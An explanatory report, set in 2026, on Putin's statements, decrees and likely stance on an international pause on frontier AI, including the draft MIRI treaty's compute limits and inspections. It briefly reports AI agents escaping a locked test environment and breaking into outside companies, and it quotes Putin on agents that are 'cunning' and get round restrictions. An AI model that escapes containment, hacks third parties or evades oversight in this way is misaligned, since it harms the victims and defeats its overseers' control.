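# Russia's position on AI regulation and international AI governance under Vladimir Putin

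## Who speaks for Russia on AI and what a global pause would ask of it

Vladimir Putin has governed Russia as president or prime minister since 1999, and the state sets its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) through his office. Russia has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat and veto in the UN Security Council, and companies that build their own AI models, though they do not lead the field. In 2026 senior people at the leading American AI companies began asking governments for ways to slow the companies' own work. Their requests gave new weight to an older proposal for a global pause, in which states would agree to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems for a time or until set conditions were met. This raises the question of whether Putin would endorse such an agreement.

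His answer matters because a pause that leaves out a capable country may do little more than give that country time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They do not say who that would be, and Russia is not the obvious candidate. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China put pressure on reluctant states, with sanctions if necessary. Such pressure is less effective against Russia than against most countries. Russia can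 veto any Security Council resolution that would impose or enforce a pause, and its nuclear arsenal makes using force against it extremely dangerous.

Russia trails the leaders in AI, so it has reason to like an agreement that stops them from pulling further ahead, and reason to dislike one that forbids it to catch up. Which reason matters more depends on the agreement's terms and on who in Moscow is judging them.

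### Who makes the policy and who voices it

Putin sets Russia's AI policy by decree. His *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019) approved a national AI strategy running to 2030 and ordered the government to report to him every year on its progress. On 26 February 2026 he added a presidential commission on AI. According to *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*, a report by the state news agency TASS, the commission will coordinate federal and regional bodies and the central bank, and work out measures for Russia's "technological leadership". Those measures cover foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and used as the base for many applications), compute (the chips and data centres that train and run such models), electronic components and the electricity supply. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and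 his ex-bodyguard* (2026), the commission must also analyse "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinate measures to neutralise them. The body best placed to advise Putin on a pause is therefore also responsible for promoting the technology a pause would limit. Its duty to analyse risks could lead it to consider a loss of human control over AI, but "key risks and threats" could just as easily mean foreign sabotage.

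Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, jointly chair the commission. Meduza lists Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, Digital Development Minister Maksut Shadayev and Alexander Bortnikov, head of the FSB security service, among its members. A government subcommittee, also under Grigorenko, sits below the commission, and the regional bodies that Putin told governors to set up by 1 June sit below the subcommittee. The law firm KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* calls this a three-tier system with the presidential commission as its headquarters. In November 2026 Putin proposed an update of the national strategy and a national action plan, and the business magazine Expert reported that the commission is responsible for the drafting. Two months earlier he had ordered the centralised collection of data for training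 sovereign models, the official term for foundation models that Russia develops, trains and controls at home.

Ministries handle the rest. The digital ministry handles rules for civilian AI, and the defence ministry decides what the armed forces buy and use. The foreign ministry speaks and votes for Russia abroad. Its diplomats' work includes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. The main forum for these weapons is a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a result.

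Russia's two best-known AI developers are Sber, a majority state-owned bank, and Yandex, a private internet company. Both have links to policymaking through the presidential commission, whose members include Sber's chief executive, German Gref, and a former Yandex executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan. In April 2026 Putin called company representatives and officials to the Kremlin to discuss faster AI adoption and a domestic technological base, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026).

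Few of these people can commit the state. Under Article 86 of the Russian constitution, the president directs foreign policy and can negotiate and sign treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a prime minister or foreign minister conclude a treaty without showing written authority, which most other officials need. Parliament then ratifies the important treaties by federal law. An ambassador's vote at the UN puts Russia's position on record but creates no treaty obligation. A Kremlin spokesman states the current position, which the Kremlin can drop the next day. Remarks about AI risk by Gref, a member of parliament or a television commentator may show what opinions circulate near power, but they are not binding.

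### The calls of 2026

The calls for a slowdown followed a security failure. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that use tools to plan and carry out tasks with little or no step-by-step human direction, had escaped a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted Washington to support an international effort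 to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they were asking for the means to slow development, not for a slowdown itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan: independent evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, the only step at which Russia could take part. He did not want training to stop, and he wanted chip restrictions to keep China from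 overtaking in the meantime.

The argument reached governments within two weeks. On 23 September Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Clément Delangue of the AI company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, where Russia has a permanent seat. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger verification and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Before the briefing, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, *Глава OpenAI Альтман выступит в Совбезе ООН с докладом по ИИ* (2026), described the idea of a UN body for AI and noted that American antitrust law might treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel,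 *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In the Council, his adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 24 September. The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Russia is not part of this arrangement, which does not include a pause.

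### What a pause treaty would contain

None of these appeals came with a treaty text, though such texts exist outside government. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and the MIRI draft of November 2025 is far more detailed. Scher and colleagues call its numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is also demanding and meant to last for decades if necessary, and a real negotiation could settle on much less. It is useful because it spells out what a state would have to do.

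The draft treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic steps the computers perform, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site had approved in writing. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, existing models could stay in use, and exceptions would be possible, for example for medical technology. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A Russian company that set out to match it from scratch with the same amount of computation would use three times the limit. The treaty would therefore prevent a country that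 trails from catching up, and it would conflict directly with the programme of sovereign models.

Training limits are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. (The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each member would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The figure of sixteen follows from the training limits. At half their theoretical speed in low-precision arithmetic, sixteen H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone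 with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do training that is subject to monitoring, but would struggle to reach the scale that is forbidden.

The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onwards and, by default, bar their sale to states outside it. Since the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, a state that stayed out would have few other sellers. Members would be allowed to buy chips by default, which might be the treaty's most attractive provision for a country under Western export controls, such as Russia.

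The draft's inspection rules would require the greatest change from a secretive state. Members must accept continuous verification at declared sites, through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or measurements of power use, and switch off chips whose use cannot be verified. Military and intelligence data centres are not exempt, though they may get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. If credible information points to a hidden site, the host must open it within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, up to twenty times a year. The inspected state has a say over which inspectors come. The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI markedly more capable or cheaper to train, and provides for interviews with scientists and for American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

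The treaty's Executive Council approves inspections and can amend the treaty, always by consensus, and it starts with only two members, the United States and China. Russia would have no equivalent of its UN veto. Washington and Beijing would receive everything the treaty's technical body collects, but the draft doesn't guarantee other members the same access. Scher and colleagues leave the council's later membership to negotiation and acknowledge that the permanent members of the Security Council will join the agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. Moscow would presumably begin by demanding a seat on the council.

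Even that might not bring agreement on the enforcement article. As a last resort, it lets a member sabotage or bomb facilities in any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence of forbidden work there. Members must not regard a proportionate strike as aggression. Any nuclear power would find it hard to give up in advance its right to answer an attack on its territory.

### Four degrees of endorsement

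A leader can endorse a pause without accepting any of this. Support can take four forms, each a greater commitment than the one before. The first is speaking in favour of a pause. The second is having his diplomats vote for a non-binding text, typically a resolution of the UN General Assembly. Drafts on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where delegations may add an explanation of vote, a formal statement of their reasons. The third form is signing a binding treaty or protocol, which diplomats call a legally binding instrument because it creates obligations for the states that join it. The fourth is accepting inspection by letting foreign officials check compliance on Russian soil. Signing and inspection are separate steps because a treaty need not provide for inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no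 inspectorate.

Putin's speeches are weak evidence of his commitment to a position. He can praise international cooperation on AI to one audience and promise national leadership in it to another, then drop either position without consequence. His speeches are still worth reading because officials take their cue from him, and because repeating a position for years makes it more awkward to reverse. The Kremlin's own transcripts are the best source for them. Reports in state media such as TASS are good evidence that an official said something, but not that it is true.

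Votes are public and harder to explain away, but they, too, often require no sacrifice. A state can support a resolution that obliges it to do nothing, or one that mainly embarrasses a rival. A vote against a large majority is better evidence of a government's position, because the government has accepted some isolation to cast it. Its explanation of vote may show whether it objects to the aim or only to the wording or the forum.

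Domestic laws and decrees are a better guide to Russia's priorities than speeches, because they bind ministries and companies, and budgets follow them. But they bind only within Russia, and Putin can change a policy he made by decree with another decree. They are indirectly relevant to a pause because a decree that orders more compute and more foundation models shows what Putin would have to give up.

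Conduct deserves the most weight as evidence, because a government cannot use weapons, spend money on data centres, or admit or turn away inspectors for show as easily as it can give a speech. But conduct can also mislead. A country short of chips would stay under a training limit whether it wanted to or not, so restraint is evidence of Putin's intentions only where Russia could have exceeded the limit.

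## Putin's speeches on AI as a source of power and growth

Putin's speeches are weak evidence of which agreements he would sign, but in them he explains why he wants AI. They show what he might expect to lose from a pause in AI development, or hope to gain from one. Between 2017 and 2026, his main argument shifted from the power that leading in AI would bring to the danger of depending on foreign AI.

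### The open lesson of 2017

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin visited the Yaroslavl region and led an online lesson about careers and technology. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. The Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), includes only his opening remarks, which do not mention AI. In them he told the pupils that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty.

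Putin spoke about AI later in the lesson, and his words are known from press reports. The Russian agency Regnum, in *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*, quotes the famous sentence as «Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере, будет властелином мира», usually translated as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vlastelin*, the word translated as "ruler", is grand and bookish, and Russians know it from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*.

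The sentence made headlines abroad, as in Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Putin's surrounding remarks were more cautious and make it read less like a declaration of intent. He spoke of "colossal opportunities" but also of threats that were hard to predict. He said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, according to AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017). GantNews reported him as saying that if Russia came to lead, it would share its technology with the world as it already did with nuclear technology. That offer is less generous than it sounds, because Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad and the buyers often rely on it for fuel and servicing for years afterwards.

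These remarks contain the best case for a pause in any of Putin's speeches on AI's value. If the leader in AI will rule the world, and Russia is unlikely to lead, then Russia gains from an agreement that stops everyone. Putin did not draw that conclusion, and proposed instead that Russia prevent a monopoly by winning the race and sharing its technology.

### From leadership to sovereignty

Since 2019 Putin has given most of his speeches on AI at AI Journey, a yearly conference in Moscow organised by Sber, the state-owned bank. He spoke there on 9 November 2019, a month after he approved the national AI strategy. The conference drew more than 5,000 participants and 1,000 companies, according to Sviaz's *Vladimir Putin spoke at the Artificial Intelligence Journey conference at Expocentre Fairgrounds*. TASS reported that he wanted Russia to become "one of the global leaders" in AI because its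 place in the world depended on it. He also compared AI to the voyages of discovery and to space flight. He said "strong" AI, meaning systems that would surpass people in key activities, might be a breakthrough "for the entire civilisation", according to *Putin Explains How AI Research Can Help Bring About New Civilisational Breakthroughs* (2019).

The conference met online a year later, in December 2020, and the tone was darker. Putin recalled large companies and even countries that had "slept through" a technological breakthrough and been swept off the historical stage, TASS reported in *Artificial intelligence is not about hype, it will not 'fade away'*.

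Putin returned to the monopoly argument at a conference on 24 November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's public release and while Russia was under heavy Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. He said many AI systems were "trained on Western data for the Western market" and ignored or cancelled Russian culture, according to The Moscow Times (2023). News reports such as Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) made his complaint sound global, but the sentence TASS quoted in *West's monopoly on AI 'dangerous' — Putin* concerns dominance within Russia: "Monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable, dangerous and impermissible."

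The words "in Russia" narrow Putin's 2017 objection, which was to anyone winning a monopoly anywhere. A global pause might prevent such a monopoly, but he can address foreign dominance of the Russian market at home by funding Russian companies and keeping foreign ones out. According to the retelling in Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023), he also called for a "multipolar" technological world, so he had not dropped the wider complaint altogether. But his practical demand was for Russian models.

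Putin's speech of 11 December 2024 is the hardest to reconcile with a pause. He said that a growing number of experts expected reasoning models to lead to strong AI in the foreseeable future, and that Russia had a duty to act as one of the "equal participants in the global race to create a strong artificial intelligence", according to the Kremlin's transcript, *AI Journey international conference* (2024). The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent such systems. Putin also said that Russia needed its own research to have "worldview sovereignty", because the people who build an AI system are guided by their own values, language and history.

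On 19 November 2025 Putin argued for sovereignty at greater length. He said generative models spread information on such a scale that they could shape how whole countries think. "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," he said, as quoted in TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin*. He said Russia therefore needed a full range of its own models, with Russian specialists supervising every stage from training to final testing. He wanted government, security and law enforcement to rely solely on Russian technology, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions — Putin* (2025). In June 2026 he told the St Petersburg economic forum, Russia's main gathering for investors, that a "race for sovereignty" was gaining momentum, TASS (2026) reported.

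### The Kremlin meeting and the revision of 2026

The head of the FSB attended Putin's Kremlin meeting on AI on 10 April 2026, as photographs in BTA's *Russia Putin* (2026) show. Linking AI to national defence was a key topic, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Putin also wanted Russian developers to design and train foundation models without relying on foreign software libraries. This is demanding because AI developers almost everywhere build on open-source tools of American origin, such as PyTorch.

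*Putin orders major AI project* (2026) reports that Putin told the government to write a national plan for bringing AI into every sector by 2030, including industry, logistics, energy and education. He also asked for a risk assessment, advances in defence and security, and the promotion of Russian products abroad. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) suggests that the use of AI in the Israeli and American war on Iran may have prompted the orders, but allows that the timing might be a coincidence. Putin had already linked AI to defence before that war.

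On 26 November 2026 Putin spoke again at AI Journey, which he attended with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He recalled his 2017 remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world (he said he had made it ten years earlier), and said that the situation had since changed radically. He said that owning even the newest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development, according to the Russian agency Prime's *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026). In his view, a country that wanted to lead had to get people and autonomous systems working together, and reorganise its management, production and social services around them.

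Putin also returned to the subject of monopoly. He expected AI to stop being an exclusive commodity as it spread through the economy and daily life, and to become "a public good that is pointless and impossible to monopolize", in the wording of TASS's *IN BRIEF*.

Putin's 2026 speech departs less from his 2017 claim than it seems to. The earlier claim was about leading in AI, whereas the 2026 speech was about owning the latest models. Someone can believe that the leader will dominate and also that leadership now depends on how widely a country uses AI. Putin said that simply creating advanced models was not enough, but he promised in the same speech that Russia would keep developing its own foundation models.

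### Which arguments grew and which faded

Judging by his conference speeches alone, Putin now puts less emphasis on the military case for AI. In 2017 he told schoolchildren that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have "no other choice but to surrender", according to AAP's *Putin: Leader in AI will rule world* (2017). In his AI Journey speech of December 2024 he still named defence before the economy among the purposes of AI. By November 2026 he spoke of military use mainly as a danger, saying that AI could become a more powerful instrument for creation or for harm, including in the military and security spheres.

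Outside the conference, Putin has increasingly made the military argument for AI. In late December 2025 he met the permanent members of Russia's Security Council, the small group of officials who advise him on security. He made AI for national security and defence the first item and asked Defence Minister Belousov to open the discussion, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025). The April meeting took up the same theme. Putin evidently talks about AI as a weapon more readily with generals and security chiefs than with software developers and foreign guests, so his conference speeches understate how much the military side matters to him.

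Putin's economic argument for AI has become more specific. In 2019 he promised comfortable cities and good healthcare. In 2024 he credited AI with cutting burglaries in Moscow by a factor of almost 35, without allowing for other causes. In November 2025 he set a target for AI to contribute more than 11 trillion roubles to gross domestic product by 2030 (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). That was about $137 billion at the time, or roughly 5 per cent of Russia's output in 2024. Officials have plenty of room to report success, because nobody can cleanly separate what AI adds to a factory's output from the effect of new machines or better management.

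The labour shortage is a newer part of Putin's case for AI. His address of December 2024 does not mention it. In November 2026 he said that Russia was developing amid "serious demographic challenges and a shortage of labor resources", and that AI offered a real chance to overcome them. He expected AI agents to replace mid-level specialists in some fields soon, according to the business daily Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). Politicians elsewhere tend to worry about this, but Putin can present it as relief because small generations are entering Russia's workforce and the war is taking men out of it. A pause would not necessarily remove that relief, because the MIRI draft lets countries keep using their existing models. A pause would do more harm if those models turned out to be too unreliable to do the jobs and only further training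 could fix them.

Among the themes of Putin's speeches on AI, control over values and culture has grown most. In 2023 he complained that an algorithm trained only on English-language data might treat Russia, with its music, science and literature, as if it did not exist. In October 2025 he told the Russian Geographical Society that only Russian culture, history and traditional values could support "precisely sovereign models", according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. A year later he warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on unnoticed to millions of users. Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey* reported that he asked scientific and cultural institutions to build digital collections for training Russian models on Russian values.

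This concern has a real basis, since developers choose what their models learn and how they answer, and a model trained mostly on English text may serve Russian users badly. But Putin's government also censors the press and has an interest in what a chatbot tells Russians about the war. The argument suits him either way, because it lets him treat any foreign model as dangerous, however good or cheap it is. A pause agreement might offer access to American or Chinese models to countries that stop training their own, but on this view that offer would do little to persuade Russia.

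Putin's fear of being cut off stems from the aftermath of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when many foreign suppliers left Russia and companies lost support for software they depended on. "Our partners simply left," he said in November 2026, according to Pravda.ru. He said Russia must never again be in a position where somebody can press a button and make everything stop working, or covertly use a program for their own ends.

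Putin's distrust of foreign control over technology is a serious obstacle to a treaty with strong verification. He describes such control as a hand on a button. The MIRI draft would require members to switch off chips they cannot open to verification, under a council that starts with the United States and China. To Putin, that could look very much like foreign control.

Two older themes have become less prominent in Putin's speeches. He used to express the hope that Russia might lead the world in AI and then share the technology. He also spoke of strong AI with wonder throughout his 2019 speech and presented it as a national duty in 2024, but TASS's long list of key statements from November 2026 does not mention it.

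### What a bank's showcase can reveal

Sber, the host, has a commercial interest in AI. It develops the GigaChat models and sells products based on them. Its chief executive, Gref, told Putin in 2023 that about $1 billion of investment in AI was bringing in around $3 billion a year, according to a Reuters story published by Aaj, *Putin says West cannot have AI monopoly*. Gref shows Putin round an exhibition before he speaks. In 2024 the exhibits included a smart ring that reads biometric data and a Sber system that sorts the questions citizens send to Putin's annual phone-in. Putin then praised the system in his speech and said of the new reasoning models, "Our colleagues have just briefed me about it."

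Some of what Putin tells the conference about the state of AI repeats what his hosts have just told him. Attendees generally want money, electricity and light regulation, and he usually promises to help with all three. His enthusiasm there is weak evidence of how he would weigh a warning from his own security services that the most capable AI systems had become dangerous, because he would be unlikely to mention such a warning at a trade conference if he had received one.

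The speeches are more reliable on points that Putin also makes at events Sber doesn't host. He has argued for sovereign AI before geographers, in the Kremlin and, in November 2024, at the Valdai Club, an annual meeting with foreign-policy experts. Officials treated the Valdai remarks as instructions and added them to a school lesson, which makes the position harder to abandon than praise for a bank. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new 'patriotic' lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the education ministry changed a patriotic lesson at the last minute so that pupils in grades 8 to 11 would study his words on AI, the first time the government had changed the course mid-term because of a presidential speech.

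Putin sometimes says things that his hosts would not have chosen. In November 2026 he told AI developers at a bank's headquarters that the most advanced models were becoming ever more expensive, that their commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed" and that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). The setting makes it more credible that the doubt is his own, though it is also convenient for him to express it, because Russia cannot match the spending of the leaders in AI.

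### A change of view or a virtue made of lag

There are good grounds for suspecting that Putin's theory that money and the newest models no longer decide the outcome is an excuse, since Russia is behind in both. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian experts at the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, put the country three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Sanctions block imports of the chips that would help it catch up. According to *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026), from RIA Novosti's Crimean service, Putin conceded in the same speech that some countries invest far more money, but said Russia's specialists were intellectually competitive. *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a commentary on the Bulgarian opinion site Pogled.info, called the revision both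 a sober diagnosis of the market and a forced manoeuvre.

Putin's speeches also suggest a genuine, gradual shift towards using AI. In December 2024, in the speech that called for a race to strong AI, he said that Russia must lead in "the scale of using artificial intelligence" as well as in creating it. The output target followed in 2025, and the goal of AI in every sector in April 2026. In November 2026 he asked investors to shift their focus towards finished products that businesses could use. If the emphasis on use were only an excuse for falling behind, he probably would not have introduced it while still urging Russians to compete for strong AI. The emphasis is also sensible, because a country gains little from an excellent model that its factories and hospitals do not use.

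Putin's spending priorities do not show whether he still expects foundation models to make Russia superior to other countries. He is still backing Russian models, though the cheapest course would be to adapt the free ones that Chinese companies publish and put the money into AI adoption. That suggests he still cares about foundation models, but his fears about foreign values and foreign suppliers would explain the choice even if he no longer expected that advantage.

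The claim that nobody can monopolise AI is the least convincing part of the revision, because it conflicts with the rest of the speech. If AI were becoming a public good that no one could control, no foreigner would have a button to press, and Russia would not need to pay for its own models, data centres and power stations. Putin seems to believe that such a button exists. Most likely, he came to see the importance of adoption over several years, and in 2026 also used it to make Russia's position sound better than it is.

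Putin's revised view of AI offers arguments both for and against a pause. If the gains come from spreading AI that already exists, a limit on training the most advanced models would do Russia little harm and would curb spending whose returns, as Putin has pointed out, are not guaranteed. He could use these arguments if he ever wanted to support a pause. But he has less reason to stop the winner of the AI race now that he no longer thinks it will rule the world. Since dependence is his main fear, he would also be reluctant to let Washington and Beijing decide which models Russia may train.

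## What Putin and his officials say about slowing or stopping AI

On 1 October 2026, less than three weeks after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, Putin brought up the idea of a slowdown himself and said that nobody can stop technical progress. He did not say that a slowdown would be harmful or that Russia would stay out of one, and in the same speech he described dangers that supporters of a pause also describe. Two of his officials had already responded to the American calls in September, and his spokesman talked about AI as a weapon two weeks after the speech. These remarks are the most direct evidence of how Moscow sees a global pause. Because they are only statements, they bear on the lowest of the four degrees of endorsement, which is speaking in favour.

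### The Valdai Club session of 1 October 2026

Putin made the remark at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, where he gives a long address and then answers questions. The 2026 theme was responsibility for the future. When the moderator, Fyodor Lukyanov, said the club had called its yearly report "Don't Panic", Putin replied that the title had not made the acute problems go away, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet.

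Near the start of his Valdai speech, Putin said that technology offered "fantastic prospects" but also took the possibility of universal destruction to a new level. He said this destruction could come from war, rapid damage to the environment, or the loss of control over technological processes already under way, according to Комсомольская правда's *Выступление и речь Владимира Путина на форуме Валдай 1 октября 2026 года* (2026). He did not mention AI in that sentence, and "technological processes" could cover an engineered virus as well as a computer program.

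Putin also discussed in the address what AI might do to people's minds. He said experts feared that deliberately tuned algorithms could make everyone alike. He called this "digital totalitarianism", and Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, put the phrase in its headline. He also mentioned "careful digitalisation", which Channel Five, a Russian television station, explains as refusing to let AI spread unchecked into areas that matter for people's moral development. Both remarks reflect his familiar worries about foreign values. The danger he describes comes from whoever sets the algorithm, so pausing the training of new models would do little to reduce it.

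According to Channel Five's summary, he then noted that the world was discussing whether to slow research and development deliberately so that technology does not escape human control. He replied, "The history of humanity shows that it is impossible to stop technical progress." He added that people must understand the consequences of progress, above all in military affairs.

Putin then said that AI already makes some decisions by itself, guided by "its own understanding of expediency". According to Prime, he said this applied to both civilian and military uses, and that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility. He gave no example in the reported remarks, but the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July would fit the description, as would a drone that picks its own target.

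To show what could go wrong, Putin told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported an American missile launch (of five missiles, in the version quoted by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster). Petrov correctly suspected a fault in the system. Putin said that any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory launch, meaning one ordered before the enemy's missiles land, and that everything could have turned out quite differently with AI in Petrov's place.

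The story supports a narrower lesson than the words "any algorithm" suggest. The alarm came from a satellite system that had misidentified sunlight as rocket flames. Petrov later explained that he doubted it partly because a real American attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles. A programmer could write that rule into software but could not foresee every reason for doubt, and an experienced officer may think of a new one during an alarm. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it has little to do with how large a model anyone may train.

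Putin said that the limits on using AI in security were directly tied to the survival of humanity, and that such technology makes weapons more effective and conflicts more destructive. He ended by calling for an "unbiased professional international discussion" of how states wage war today and how to keep war within humanitarian bounds. He had begun with a question about research, but by the end he was no longer talking about slowing development.

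Putin made his remark about rules for AI more than an hour later, after Lukyanov asked him about AI at 20:35, according to a running log of the session by the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets. Putin said that AI's possibilities were colossal and that it was developing too fast for people to forecast the consequences. He said experts put the number of connections in AI at about 5 trillion, compared with some 1,000 trillion in the human cortex. He added that the brain runs on 20 watts, while AI needs infrastructure on the scale of nuclear or hydroelectric power stations, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

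He concluded that AI, "at least for today", can and should serve as a tool in human hands and that a person must make the final decision, according to the Moscow channel Moskva 24. The state broadcaster RT reported him as saying it would be very good to work out rules for using AI in time and "in the interests of all humanity". In the reported answer, he named no forum or deadline, and no rule other than that a person must make the final decision.

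"At least for today" is an important qualification. Putin's comparison crudely treats a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in it, as if they were connections between brain cells. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so on his figure AI has grown almost thirtyfold in six years and would have to grow another 200-fold to match the brain. Even if the comparison is taken seriously, it gives no assurance about the 2030s, the period a pause agreement would have to cover.

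In the address, Putin said that AI already makes decisions on its own, but in the answer he described it as a tool that a person holds. He may have meant that AI should be a tool and sometimes isn't. Or his speechwriters may have absorbed more of the debate about loss of control than he has, since his less prepared answer was more relaxed. Vedomosti reported that when Lukyanov asked Putin whether he used chatbots himself, he said that he used the presidential administration, which used everything humanity had invented.

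### Gunpowder in 2024, cunning agents in 2026

In a February 2024 interview in Moscow, Putin had already told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that it was impossible to stop research in genetics or AI, just as it had once been impossible to stop the use of gunpowder. Carlson had asked him when the empire of AI would begin. Putin first talked about genetic engineering and Elon Musk's brain implants, and said that nobody could stop Musk but that people should try to reach an understanding with him, because such work needed rules.

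Putin recalled that the nuclear powers had begun to reach agreements once they understood that careless use of their weapons could destroy humanity. Likewise, he said, the time would come for an international agreement on how to regulate AI once people recognised that its uncontrolled development was a threat.

In this earlier answer, Putin went further than in anything reported from Valdai. He saw danger in developing AI as well as in using it, and he said what would have to happen before states could agree. But the agreement he described would only regulate AI, and he had just ruled out stopping the research. The interview is therefore evidence that he would one day back international rules, but much weaker evidence that he would back a halt.

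At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin said the law should set limits for AI agents, "the steps they cannot take without human oversight and participation", as TASS quotes him. He added that agents were becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and were getting round some restrictions, or trying to. He also asked for legal rules on transactions that AI carries out and, according to Vedomosti, on multi-agent systems, in which one agent splits up a task and hands the parts to others.

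The proposal would limit what agents may do once they are in use. A company could train an agent of any capability, provided that the agent asked a person before taking certain steps. The rules would also be domestic, with no foreign state involved. Still, the proposal shows that Putin is willing to restrict AI when he sees a specific danger, and that by November he considered evasive software a practical problem.

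He also said in that speech that no bans would stop the adoption of AI. Vedomosti places the remark after a complaint about "shadow" AI, the unapproved use of chatbots, including foreign ones, which can leak personal data and trade secrets. He meant that people will use these products whatever the rules are, not that a pause in AI development would fail. He is probably right, since millions of office workers can open a chatbot on their phones and no employer can watch them all. A limit on training the largest models would apply to a handful of companies with enormous data centres, so the failure of bans on chatbot use would be little evidence that such a limit would fail.

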